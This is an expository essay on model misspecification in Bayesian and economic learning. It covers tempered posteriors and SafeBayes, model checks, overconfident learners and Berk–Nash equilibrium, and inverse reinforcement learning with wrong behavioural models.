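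Using less of the evidence might seem merely cautious, but there is a deeper reason why it works. Let $p_0$ be the true density and $\theta^*$ the best wrong fit, and define a new class of hypotheses:

$$q_\theta(x,y) = p_0(x,y)\left[\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\eta}.$$

When $\theta = \theta^*$, the bracket equals 1 and $q_\theta$ is the truth, so the new class is correctly specified. Ordinary updating on this class gives exactly the tempered posterior, because $p_0$ and $p_{\theta^*}$ do not depend on $\theta$ and cancel out, so the learner does not need to know them. The argument requires that no $q_\theta$ has a total probability above 1, which holds in this setting whenever $\eta$ is below some critical value. The learner then settles on the best-fitting wrong model, though more slowly by a factor of about $1/\eta$.

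The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate a suitable $\eta$ from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it predicts each observation from those before it and adds up the losses. It then chooses the $\eta$ with the smallest total.

SafeBayes scores each $\eta$ by the average log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, because scoring the blend of hypotheses would reward hypercompression. Suppose that two hypotheses give the next observation densities of 4 and 0.01, while a third gives it 1. An equal blend of the first two gives it about 2, which beats the third. But their average log loss is 1.6, compared with 0 for the third, so SafeBayes would favor an $\eta$ that concentrates the posterior on the third.

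In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the true line. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error on the uneven data as on the comparison data, which is as good as one could expect when half of the observations are uninformative. When the learner's assumption was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than standard Bayes. Several familiar methods of choosing a model, including the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, had severe problems with the uneven data. Choosing $\eta$ by standard Bayesian methods also had severe problems, because these methods score the blend.

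### What tempering can and cannot repair

Tempering can also correct intervals that are too narrow because the learner has assumed too little noise. In an example from *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), a 95% interval contains the target only about 56% of the time. An $\eta$ of about 0.16 would widen the interval by a factor of 2.5 and restore 95% coverage.

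With several parameters, a single power cannot in general make the uncertainty of every parameter match the sandwich formula, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. There are many rules for choosing the power. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) reports a comparison of several by Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin, who found that none worked reliably under severe misspecification.

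Other recent results suggest that tempering matters less for prediction than Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments might imply. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof that, as the sample grows, a tempered posterior's predictions converge to those of the maximum likelihood fit for any $\eta$ in a fixed range. This is compatible with the experiments, in which standard Bayes also recovered once the sample was very large. Tempering helped at smaller samples, when the learner had many inputs to choose from and too little data to rule them out.

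An ordinary posterior, tempered or not, normally narrows to a single hypothesis. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2025) proposes a posterior that depends on how well the whole blend of hypotheses predicts. If the model class is wrong, this posterior settles on the best-predicting blend and stays spread out however much data arrives. It is hard to calculate because its defining equation has the unknown posterior on both sides, but *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that is easier to compute. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) also takes a prediction-oriented approach, to keep confidence in an incorrect model from growing. Keeping some uncertainty is an improvement, but the blend in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments did well on one measure of prediction and badly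 on another, which is a reason for caution.

Some methods keep the simple model and correct only its margins of error. *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification* (2026) does this for grouped data, such as pupils within schools, by building on the Bayesian bootstrap. This bootstrap refits a model many times with random weights on the observations, so the spread of the results comes from the data, not the model's assumptions about noise.

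Neither tempering nor blending would help the learner with the alternating coin. Each hypothesis in its class assigns equal probability to every ordering of 50 heads and 50 tails, and so does any blend of them. Tempering would only make the learner less certain of the correct frequency, 0.5. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material* acknowledges that SafeBayes cannot handle some problems. In such cases someone has to notice that the model's structure is wrong and change it.

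### How to detect a wrong structure

The simplest check is to plot the residuals. If Grünwald and van Ommen's learner had fitted a flat line and plotted its residuals against $x$, half of them would have been at exactly the same spot, with the rest scattered on either side. Plots can show how a model is wrong, even to someone with no alternative in mind.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) gives two examples from Gelman's research on American politics. One model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data did not match the fitted curves, so the researchers let the effect vary by state and found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut. Another model assumed that redrawing electoral districts shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A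 graph showed that redrawing mainly reduced whatever advantage either party already had.

A residual plot shows a pattern only if the analyst plots the residuals against the right variable. The alternating coin's residuals form a zigzag when plotted in toss order, but a histogram of them shows nothing unusual. With 50 inputs, a pattern may depend on a combination of them that nobody thinks to plot. A very flexible model can also fit the noise so closely that the residuals look harmless.

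The economist James Ramsey's RESET test, published in 1969, checks for curvature without requiring the analyst to choose a variable. The analyst fits a linear regression, then adds the squares and perhaps cubes of its predictions as extra inputs. If these improve the fit by more than chance would explain, the linear form is wrong. Given enough data, the test would easily detect the parabola between 0 and 1. But suppose $y = z + x^2$, where $x$ is spread evenly around zero and unrelated to $z$. The best linear fit gives $x$ almost no weight, so the powers of its predictions contain almost no information about $x^2$, and the test will usually miss the curve. The test also examines only the average relationship between inputs and response. That relationship was linear in Grünwald and van Ommen's data, so RESET is not suited to finding their problem. Other tests check whether the size of the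 residuals depends on the inputs.

Bayesian statisticians often use posterior predictive checks. The analyst simulates new datasets $y^{\text{rep}}$ from the fitted model, chooses a summary $T$ of the data, and calculates

$$p = \Pr\left(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\right).$$

A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the model would rarely produce data like the real data, at least in that respect. Gelman, Meng and Stern argued in 1996 that every meaningful Bayesian analysis should include some check of this kind. As *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) notes, the check uses only the chosen summary of the data. For the alternating coin, $p$ is close to one half if $T$ is the number of heads, so the model passes, but $p$ is practically zero if $T$ is the number of runs.

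A posterior predictive check can miss a misspecification even when it uses a sensible summary of the data. In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) fitted a straight line to 50 points that he had generated from a curve with occasional extreme values. The curvature was visible on a graph, but a check that measured it by comparing the points at the two ends with those in the middle gave a $p$ of 0.116, which is not low enough to reject the line. The extreme values had inflated the model's noise estimate so much that its simulated data often looked just as curved by chance. When he added a squared term and allowed for extreme values, the coefficient of the squared term was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

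These checks also tend to be lenient because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) notes that in large samples the checks' $p$-values are known to concentrate away from 0 and 1. It also shows that such a check, which has been proposed as a way to choose $\eta$, may be unable to identify the right value in simple Gaussian models.

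An analyst can also refit the model on different parts of the data and see whether the answers agree. This would have exposed both the parabola, whose fitted slope changes with the range of $x$, and Grünwald and van Ommen's easy points. The result depends on how the analyst divides the data. Splitting the alternating coin's tosses into a first and second half gives a frequency of 0.5 in both, but separating the odd tosses from the even ones gives frequencies of 1 and 0. Each part also has fewer observations than the full data set, so noise can hide real differences. Refitting will not reveal a missing variable that distorts every part equally.

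With enough data, a good test will reject almost any model, so it helps to know how much data that took. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* recommends an index by Bruce Lindsay and Jiawei Liu, which is roughly the sample size at which a test can reliably reject the model. For the alternating coin, a runs test needs only eight tosses, since a random ordering of four heads and four tails has eight runs less than 3% of the time. A test based on the number of heads would never detect the error. If a model takes a million observations to reject, it may be good enough for most purposes.

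### Whether checking is part of Bayesian inference

Gelman and Shalizi argue that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating, which can never favour a hypothesis that the learner left out. They compare the statistician to an employer whose agent has different interests, because a program that does Bayesian updating in effect assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while the statistician knows that they are all false. The statistician therefore has to check the program's conclusions by other means. Adding a hypothesis of "none of the above" does not solve the problem, because someone would have to specify how probable the data are under it, and that choice could change the results substantially.

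The traditional reply is to use a wider prior. Gelman and Shalizi quote Mark Schervish's textbook, which says that anyone willing to consider other distributions should include them from the start. This works very well when somebody has thought of the right alternative. Suppose the coin's observer had given strict alternation a prior probability of one in a million. After the first toss, each toss that fit the pattern would double the odds of alternation against a fair coin with independent tosses. The two would be about equally likely after 21 tosses, and alternation would be about 1,000 times as likely after 31, with no need for a separate check.

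Others prefer nonparametric models, which have no fixed number of parameters and can fit curves of almost any shape. Gelman and Shalizi are sympathetic to this, and would usually rather expand a model than choose between two rivals. But they note that nonparametric models also make assumptions, for example that observations are independent given the inputs. A model of the coin's bias that treats the tosses as independent will miss the alternation, however flexible it is. Bayesian intervals from nonparametric models can also lack the long-run accuracy that those from ordinary models have in large samples. Jewson agrees that even very complex models can be misspecified.

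Grünwald and van Ommen's results are further evidence that a wider model class is not always better. Their learner already had far more curves than it needed, and giving it more inputs made things worse because every hypothesis still assumed the same noise level at all inputs. Letting the noise vary with the inputs would have addressed this error. A wider class helps if it relaxes the wrong assumption, and analysts often need a check to find out which assumption is wrong.

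Kruschke accepts that analysts need checks to escape the class of models they started with, but thinks they should complete each check by fitting an expanded model. He worries that someone who wants to reject a model can keep trying summaries until one gives a small $p$-value, while someone who likes the model can stop at the first summary that does not. He is right that the expanded model gave a clearer answer in his example. He also suggests that noticing a pattern in a graph may itself be Bayesian, since some cognitive scientists describe perception that way. This is less convincing, because even if the brain does work like that, the analyst cannot write down its prior over patterns or include it in the model.

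One clear advantage of checks is that they can reveal a problem before anyone has a solution, as in Gelman and Shalizi's example of Mercury's orbit. But checks also depend on prior beliefs, because someone has to think of counting the runs. In practice the two approaches work best together, with a check to find the misfit and an expanded model to test a particular explanation of it.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, allowed that Kruschke might be right that a Bayesian procedure could make these comparisons. They thought an artificial intelligence programmed to do the whole analysis would fit models easily, and they could just about imagine it building new models from a stock of parts, but they did not see how it would judge whether simulated data looked enough like the real data. The philosopher Deborah Mayo had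 asked how they decide when a discrepancy is large enough to count. They conceded that they had no general answer and were still struggling with the question in their applied work.

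## An overconfident manager whose choices shape the evidence

Residual plots and the other checks in the last section can reveal that a model is wrong only if the data conflict with it. A learner whose actions determine the data may never see such a conflict. The seaweed farmers went wrong because they ignored pod size, but this learner can study every result and still end up further from the truth than when he started.

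Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, analyse someone who is certain that he is more able than he is. One of their examples is a manager who is disappointed by his team's results. He concludes that his teammates are less capable than he thought and does more of the work himself. The results get worse, and he thinks even less of his teammates.

### How the error grows

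A simplified version shows the process in numbers. Suppose that a manager's average output is

$$a + b - (e-b)^2,$$

where $a$ is his ability, $b$ measures how favourable his circumstances are, and $e$ is his effort. The best effort is equal to $b$, so hard work pays in good circumstances and is partly wasted in bad ones. Each result also contains random noise, which averages out over time. The manager doesn't know $b$, so he sets his effort equal to his estimate of it. He is certain that his ability is $a + 0.24$.

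Suppose his first estimate of $b$ is correct. He makes the right effort and produces $a+b$ on average, which is 0.24 less than he expected. Since he never doubts his ability, he looks for a lower value of $b$ that would explain the gap. If circumstances were worse than he thought by $x$, output would be lower by $x$. His effort would also have been too high by $x$, which would reduce output by another $x^2$. He therefore solves $x + x^2 = 0.24$ and lowers his estimate by 0.20.

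He now reduces his effort by 0.20, expecting output to rise by 0.04. It falls by 0.04 instead, because his original effort was right. He again blames circumstances, and his estimate is now 0.27 too low. After the next round it is 0.31 too low. (These figures assume that he keeps his effort constant in each round until the noise has averaged out.)

The manager stops revising his estimate of $b$ when output matches his expectations. If his estimate is too low by $x$, he expects $a + 0.24 + b - x$ and gets $a + b - x^2$. These are equal when $x = 0.24 + x^2$, which gives $x = 0.40$. By then he is producing 0.16 less than he could. Acting on what he learned doubled his error, because if he had been unable to change his effort, his estimate would have stayed 0.20 too low and he would have lost nothing.

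If he overrates himself by more than 0.25, the equation has no solution, and each disappointment lowers his estimate without it ever settling. Even at 0.24 there is a second solution, $x = 0.60$, and a manager who starts out more pessimistic than that will also keep growing more pessimistic. Heidhues and colleagues rule out both possibilities by assuming that a small extra mismatch between effort and circumstances always reduces output by less than an equally small worsening of circumstances does. The squared penalty violates this assumption once the mismatch exceeds 0.5.

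Their assumption ensures that there is exactly one resting point, and they prove under some further technical conditions that the manager's beliefs converge to it with probability 1. They could not use Berk's theorem because it takes the data as given. Instead, they work out which values of $b$ the manager must eventually rule out. Ruling out those values restricts the effort he can choose and therefore the results he can see, which lets him rule out more values until only one remains.

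The assumption that he is certain of his ability is a simplification, based on evidence that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. Heidhues and colleagues show that he reaches the same estimate of $b$ if he starts out unsure of his ability but consistently exaggerates his contribution to the results.

### What makes the error better or worse

Higher stakes make the error larger. If the penalty for the wrong effort were half as big, $\frac12(e-b)^2$, the manager's estimate would settle 0.28 too low and he would lose 0.04. With the full penalty, it settles 0.40 too low and he loses 0.16. A manager who knew his own ability would lose nothing in either case. The loss can also be far bigger than the original misjudgement. With a penalty of 0.9 times the mismatch, a manager who overrated himself by 0.24 would eventually lose 2.16.

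A manager who underrates himself by 0.24 does much better. His first results are better than he expected, so he overestimates his circumstances by 0.40 and works too hard. This reduces his output, so he lowers his estimate. His error goes from 0.40 to 0.15 to 0.23 and settles at 0.20, where his loss is only 0.04. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the long-run loss from underconfidence is never larger than the underconfidence itself.

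Overconfidence can also make people give up too soon. The manager who settles at 0.40 correctly expects to produce $a+b-0.16$, but he doesn't realise that he could produce $a+b$. If another job offers $a+b-0.1$, he will take it, although he would do better to stay and change his effort.

His mistake is harmless if the best effort depends only on the sum of ability and circumstances. If output is $a + b - (e-a-b)^2$, for example, he will overrate $a$ by 0.24 and underrate $b$ by the same amount, so he will get the sum right and choose the right effort. No data on output could separate $a$ from $b$ here, so they are not identifiable. Non-identifiability usually hinders learning, but in this case it keeps his error from affecting his choice. In the original problem, data from different levels of effort could separate the two, but he doesn't collect such data.

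### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Once the manager's beliefs have settled, his expectations are correct on average. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, even with infinite data, his model would pass a test that compares the distribution of his residuals with the one he expects. By contrast, fitting a line to a parabola leaves a pattern in the residuals that could reveal the error.

The evidence against the manager's model lies at levels of effort that he doesn't choose. If he raised his effort by 0.40, he would expect output to fall by 0.16, but it would rise by 0.16. With enough trials to average out the noise, he would see that something was wrong. But he sees no reason to run them, since he thinks they would lower output and he is already almost sure of $b$. In a version where output is a linear function of $b$, even a manager who plans ahead, and would sacrifice some output now to learn something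 useful, provably ends up with the same wrong belief.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave a general definition of such resting points in 2016, which they called Berk–Nash equilibrium. When the data are given, the best wrong fit is a fixed target. When a learner's action $e$ affects the data, each action can have a different best fit. In the simplest case, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is an action $e^*$ and a parameter value $\theta^*$ that satisfy two conditions:

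$$\theta^* \text{ minimises } D\big(p_0(\cdot \mid e^*)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid e^*)\big) \text{ over } \theta,$$

$$e^* \text{ maximises the expected payoff if } \theta^* \text{ is true.}$$

The first condition means the learner's belief fits the data from his own action as well as his model class allows. The second means that, given this belief, he has no reason to act differently. Neither condition requires the belief to be right about actions he doesn't take. The name combines Berk's result on wrong models with Nash equilibrium, the state of a game in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

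Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind, but it may never settle down. In a 1991 example by the economist Yaw Nyarko, a seller with a wrong model of demand switches between two prices forever, because the sales at each price make the other price look better.

### A guessing game about ability

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested the theory on 171 men, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. The participants took an intelligence test and estimated how they ranked. Seventy-nine overestimated their rank by an average of about 30 percentiles, 79 underestimated it, and 13 estimated it correctly.

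Each participant then had four attempts to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess he saw a score that was higher if he had ranked well on the test, if the hidden number was high, and if his guess was close. A participant who overrated himself would therefore tend to find his score lower than he expected and conclude that the number was low. He also had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fit his score, so he could instead conclude that he had ranked lower than he thought.

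The overconfident participants started with a guess of zero, as the instructions advised, and then moved away from the truth. Their second, third and fourth guesses were too low by an average of 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5. The increase from the second guess to the fourth was statistically significant, but the increase from the third to the fourth was not. In other rounds, the score after every guess depended only on the first guess, and the errors were 3.1, 2.7 and 2.7. This is good evidence that the participants' own choices made their errors grow. Underconfident participants guessed too high at first and then partly corrected themselves, as the theory also predicts.

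The effect on overconfident participants was about 40% smaller than predicted, largely because some of them revised their view of their ability. By the end, their average overestimate had fallen from 29 percentiles to 17, and 18% of them estimated their rank correctly. The assumption that overconfident people are completely certain of their ability is therefore too strong, at least for a test rank.

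Pride seems to explain part of the effect. Another 155 men played the game with scores based on someone else's test result. Those who overrated the other person finished about 1.1 closer to the hidden number than those who overrated themselves, and were more likely to correct their opinion. They still showed some misguided learning, so a misjudgement can start the process without pride.

Making four guesses in a laboratory is very different from managing people over a career, and the evidence from workplaces is mostly anecdotal. One example is the pattern that Jean-François Manzoni and Jean-Louis Barsoux named the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a manager supervises a disappointing employee more closely and gives him duller work, and the employee loses motivation and does worse.

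### Which wrong models survive competition

A Bayesian learner can't adopt a hypothesis outside his model class, but other people may use a different class and do better. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies when competition between model classes removes an error. In the model, each generation inherits a model class, fits it to data from the previous generation's actions, and acts on the best fit. Classes that lead to higher payoffs become more common. A few people, called mutants, then adopt a wider class than everyone else.

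A wider class of models can fit the data better and still lead to worse decisions. In one example, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and earn roughly that amount. The tax on each extra unit of income is 17% up to an income of 5.33 and 92% above it. Workers assume everyone pays a single flat rate, so they mistake their average rate for the rate on extra income and choose 5, when 4 would be best. Mutants use a wider class of models that allows the tax schedule to curve. Their data come from people earning around 5, where the rate jumps, so they conclude that taxes rise steeply everywhere and choose 3. This leaves them worse off than the workers who believe in a flat tax, so the flat-tax model survives even though the mutants correctly reject it.

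Fudenberg and Lanzani distinguish local mutations, which slightly widen the range of parameter values that people consider, from mutations that drop a whole assumption, such as a flat tax rate. If everyone's current action is strictly the best one under every best-fitting value, a local mutation changes the estimate too little to change the action, so the mutants gain nothing and the error survives. Dropping an assumption can change the estimate enough to change the action, and the old model then survives only if the new action yields a lower payoff.

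Local mutations can succeed when people are undecided between two actions. Suppose sellers can charge 2 or 10, and the true demand is 42 minus 4 times the price. Charging 2 brings in 68 on average, and charging 10 brings in 20. The sellers' model allows an intercept of at most 40 and a slope of at most 10/3. When both are at their limits, the two prices seem equally good, so some sellers charge 2 and others charge 10. This model predicts too few sales at the low price and too many at the high one.

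If 35 of every 36 sellers charge 2, sales are higher than predicted in most of the data. Mutants with slightly wider limits then raise the intercept, which makes 10 look better, and they lose money. If fewer than about 97% of sellers charge 2, the data contain more cases of lower-than-predicted sales at 10. The mutants then raise the slope instead, switch to 2 and do well. The wrong model therefore survives only where nearly everyone already charges the right price, which limits the harm it can do.

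Mutants can also overturn an error without doing better themselves. If they try an action that others rated as equally good but did not use, everyone else may learn from the results that it pays more. This can work only if the old model already allowed for the action paying more.

Mistaken beliefs are hardest to dislodge when they perfectly predict the results of the choices people actually make. No wider class of models can fit those data better, so mutants have no evidence that would push them to act differently. The overconfident manager's belief is one of these. A colleague who accepted that the manager's ability might be lower could study all the results and find that the manager's explanation fits them as well as any other. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to try a different level of effort, and Fudenberg and Lanzani deliberately leave such forced experiments out of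 their analysis.

These results are theorems about idealised populations, and nobody has tested them directly on people. Fudenberg and Lanzani do cite a 2022 experiment by Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel, in which people who faced evidence they could not explain made small adjustments but did not usually consider the correct model. The result suggests that local mutations may be the more realistic kind.

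### Choosing the most informative measurement

The manager acts to produce output, and his data are a by-product. A scientist or a computer program can instead choose each measurement in order to learn as much as possible, but a wrong model can distort that choice too. In Bayesian active learning, the learner usually picks the measurement $x$ with the greatest expected information gain,

$$E\left[\log p(y \mid \theta, x) - \log p(y \mid x)\right],$$

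which is the amount that the result $y$ should reduce uncertainty about the parameters $\theta$. The average is over results that the model itself predicts. As Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out, the learner relies on its model twice, once to choose the data and again to interpret them.

For example, if the true relationship is the parabola $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1, a learner who assumes a straight line with equal noise everywhere will measure only at 0 and 1, because points at the two ends determine a line most precisely. The fitted line approaches $y=x$, which matches the parabola exactly at both ends, so the residuals show no pattern and no test on these data could reveal the curve. The line's average squared error over the whole range is 1/30, six times that of the best straight line. Measuring at random points would have given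 a better line and some evidence that a line was wrong.

Tang and colleagues split this kind of error into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true curve, $\bar f$ the best curve in the model class and $\hat f$ the one that the learner finds. The average squared error is

$$E[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + E[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2E[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)].$$

The first part comes from using the wrong model class, and no amount of data can reduce it. The second comes from missing the best curve in the class. The third is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to cancel. For the line through the parabola's ends, the three parts are 1/180, 1/36 and 0, so most of the error comes from the choice of measurements.

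They also prove an upper limit on the error, and this limit rises as the measurements become less representative of the cases the learner must later predict. Their remedy favours measurements that are informative and representative, and at which the two kinds of error seem likely to cancel. It beat random choice and standard active learning in simulations of a line fitted to a quadratic curve, a search for sources of sound, and the timing of blood samples in a drug trial. In the last two, however, it chose the least representative data of any method, so representativeness cannot be the main reason for its success there. The proof applies to a simpler learner than the one in the simulations, and users must tune some of the method's settings by hand. The study did not involve human learners.

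### Seeing only some of other people's choices

People also learn from each other's choices, but they often see an unrepresentative sample of them. For example, a shopping website may show purchases more often than decisions not to buy. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) studies a long line of people who each receive some private information, see some of the earlier choices, and then choose.

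Selective display does not prevent learning if people know exactly how it works. Suppose that a website shows 90% of purchases and 30% of refusals, and a visitor sees 45 purchases and 15 refusals. Three quarters of the displayed choices are purchases, but a visitor who knows the display rates can divide each count by its rate and estimate that there were 50 of each. If the site instead shows every purchase and no refusals, the visitor can infer that a customer with no record refused. Zhao proves that under fairly general conditions, people who know the display rule eventually make the best choice almost every time.

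This result can fail if people are even slightly wrong about the rule. Suppose people believe the site shows every purchase, but it occasionally omits one. They will treat each omission as proof that the customer refused. Zhao proves that people can fail to learn when they believe in one display rule while another is true, even if they would learn under either rule if they knew which one applied. For any difference between rules, however small, there is a pair at least that close for which this happens. Some omissions keep occurring however long the line becomes, and each can lead the next person to a wrong choice.

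Failure here means that the probability of a wrong choice never falls to zero, so most people may still choose correctly. The theorem also does not show that every small mistake about every display rule is harmful. Because it is a purely mathematical result, it does not show whether real shoppers infer so much from a missing record.

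## Inferring what people want with a wrong model of their behaviour

Zhao's shoppers study other people's choices to find out which product is better. A learner can also study a person's choices to find out what that person wants. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the program starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it.

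Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of inferred reward functions. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate an expert can accept a wrong reward function if the robot imitates well. A wrong reward function is no use to someone who wants to know what the expert is trying to achieve.

In both cases the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. The simplest one, optimality, says that people always choose the best option. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, says that they choose better options more often:

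$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the total reward a person can expect after choosing $a$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose what is better for them. (Developers use the two-option version of this formula to train reward models from people's comparisons of AI answers.) Neither model includes habits or false beliefs, so both are misspecified for real people.

### An employee who keeps the default lunch

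Suppose that a canteen's order form has lunch A already ticked, and that an employee leaves it ticked 90% of the time and switches to lunch B otherwise. For two options worth $u_A$ and $u_B$, the Boltzmann formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(u_A - u_B).$$

A learner who assumes that $\beta$ is 1 concludes that A is better by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

If the learner is wrong only about the noise level, and the employee's true $\beta$ is 2, the real difference is 1.1. The learner has exaggerated the preference but still ranks the lunches correctly. The exaggeration matters only if the learner must weigh the preference against something else, such as an extra cost of 1.5 for lunch A. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to tasks with many steps. A demonstrator with an unexpected noise level acts like one with a rescaled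 reward function, and the value lost grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches cause very small losses.

Now suppose that the learner has the right noise level, but that ticking a box adds 3 to the log odds that the employee chooses that option. The log odds of 2.2 are then the sum of his preference and this effect, so $u_A - u_B$ is $2.2 - 3 = -0.8$, which means he prefers B. He would choose A only 31% of the time with no box ticked and only 2% with B ticked, while the learner would predict 90% in both cases. More lunches ordered on the same form will only make the learner more confident in its estimate of 2.2.

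Adding a pull toward the default to the model would remove the misspecification, but it would not reveal the true preference, because the data determine only the sum of the preference for A and the pull as long as A is always the default.

### Predicting choices without knowing preferences

The learner's predictions are perfect for as long as the form stays the same, but that doesn't show that it has inferred the person's preferences correctly. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt explains that machine learning is very good at matching quantities that appear in the data. A preference is instead a latent variable, one that the model uses and nobody observes. If the model is misspecified, the fitted preferences are only the values that make the wrong model fit the data best, so a variable labelled "utility" may not be the person's utility.

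Steinhardt's example is a shop whose records leave out the weather. Suppose a customer buys a cold drink on 90% of warm days and 10% of cool days, and warm and cool days are equally common. She buys cold drinks half the time, so a Boltzmann learner estimates that she is indifferent, even though she has a strong preference every day. If the records include something correlated with warm weather, such as whether the shop door was open, the learner may attribute her preference for cold drinks to the open door. Both models can predict well until the shop changes its habits or the season changes.

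He proposes judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including deliberately altered ones. The canteen could create an altered situation by ticking B on some forms. He admits it is unclear how to train a model this way in general, since data from the altered situations usually don't exist.

The simple model already fits the employee's choices exactly, so nothing in them would lead the learner to try another kind of model. One reader had objected that a sufficiently capable learner would keep trying other kinds until one fitted. The learner instead needs different data, as another reader suggested when he blamed such failures on data that are not rich enough.

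### Preference or bias

Suppose the canteen does vary the form and learns exactly how the employee behaves under every version. It will find that he tends to keep whatever is ticked, but it still won't know whether this is a bias that stops him getting the lunch he wants, or whether he dislikes filling in forms and is getting what he wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the planner $p$ turns reward functions into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A learner who knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly can only narrow the possibilities to pairs for which $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one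 possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

The usual way out of such problems is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave like this.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
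- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce $\pi$, and each of these pairs needs only a few more lines of code than that. A sensible account, which separates the person's wishes from their mistakes, has to contain more. Even if the learner found the sensible pair $(p, R)$, another pair of nearly the same length would fit equally well. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ does with the negative of that function. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour, but describes a person who wants the opposite and acts against those wishes.

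Such mistakes could have very serious consequences. If a machine cannot narrow down the reward function, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

This is non-identifiability rather than misspecification, because the set of planner-reward pairs contains the true one. It is also worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell knew about. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing that matters, and observing a fully rational person in enough different environments resolves most of the remaining ambiguity, but observing an irrational person in more environments may not help. Researchers normally avoid the problem by choosing a planner in advance, such as Boltzmann rationality, but if they choose the wrong one, their model is misspecified.

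The argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. They also consider treating biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. They reject this approach because it seems extremely difficult and assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

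They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For example, most people would probably say that the employee is making a mistake if he complains about lunch A every afternoon.

### Which errors leave the ranking intact

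Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a behavioural model can be before it gives the wrong reward function. Suppose that the true reward function $R^*$ produces behaviour $g(R^*)$, while the learner believes that behaviour comes from a different function, $f$. With unlimited data the learner settles on some $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

$f$ is called robust to this error if $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$ for every possible $R^*$. Two reward functions might count as equivalent if they agree on the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), or only if they rank all policies in the same order.

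Skalse and Abate prove that the optimality model is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. The Boltzmann model is much more robust. It gives the right best policy as long as the person gives every action some chance and chooses the best ones most often, even if their behaviour differs from the model in other ways. For it to give the right whole ranking, only the value of $\beta$ can be wrong. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people trade reward against keeping their behaviour random. For this model to give the right whole ranking, only the weight on randomness can be wrong.

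The ticked box breaks the condition for the best policy, because the employee's most frequent choice is not the lunch he prefers. A pull of 1 would have been harmless for him, since he would then prefer A by 1.2. But the model is not robust to that pull either, because someone who preferred B by 0.5 would still choose A 62% of the time, and the learner would wrongly infer that this person prefers A.

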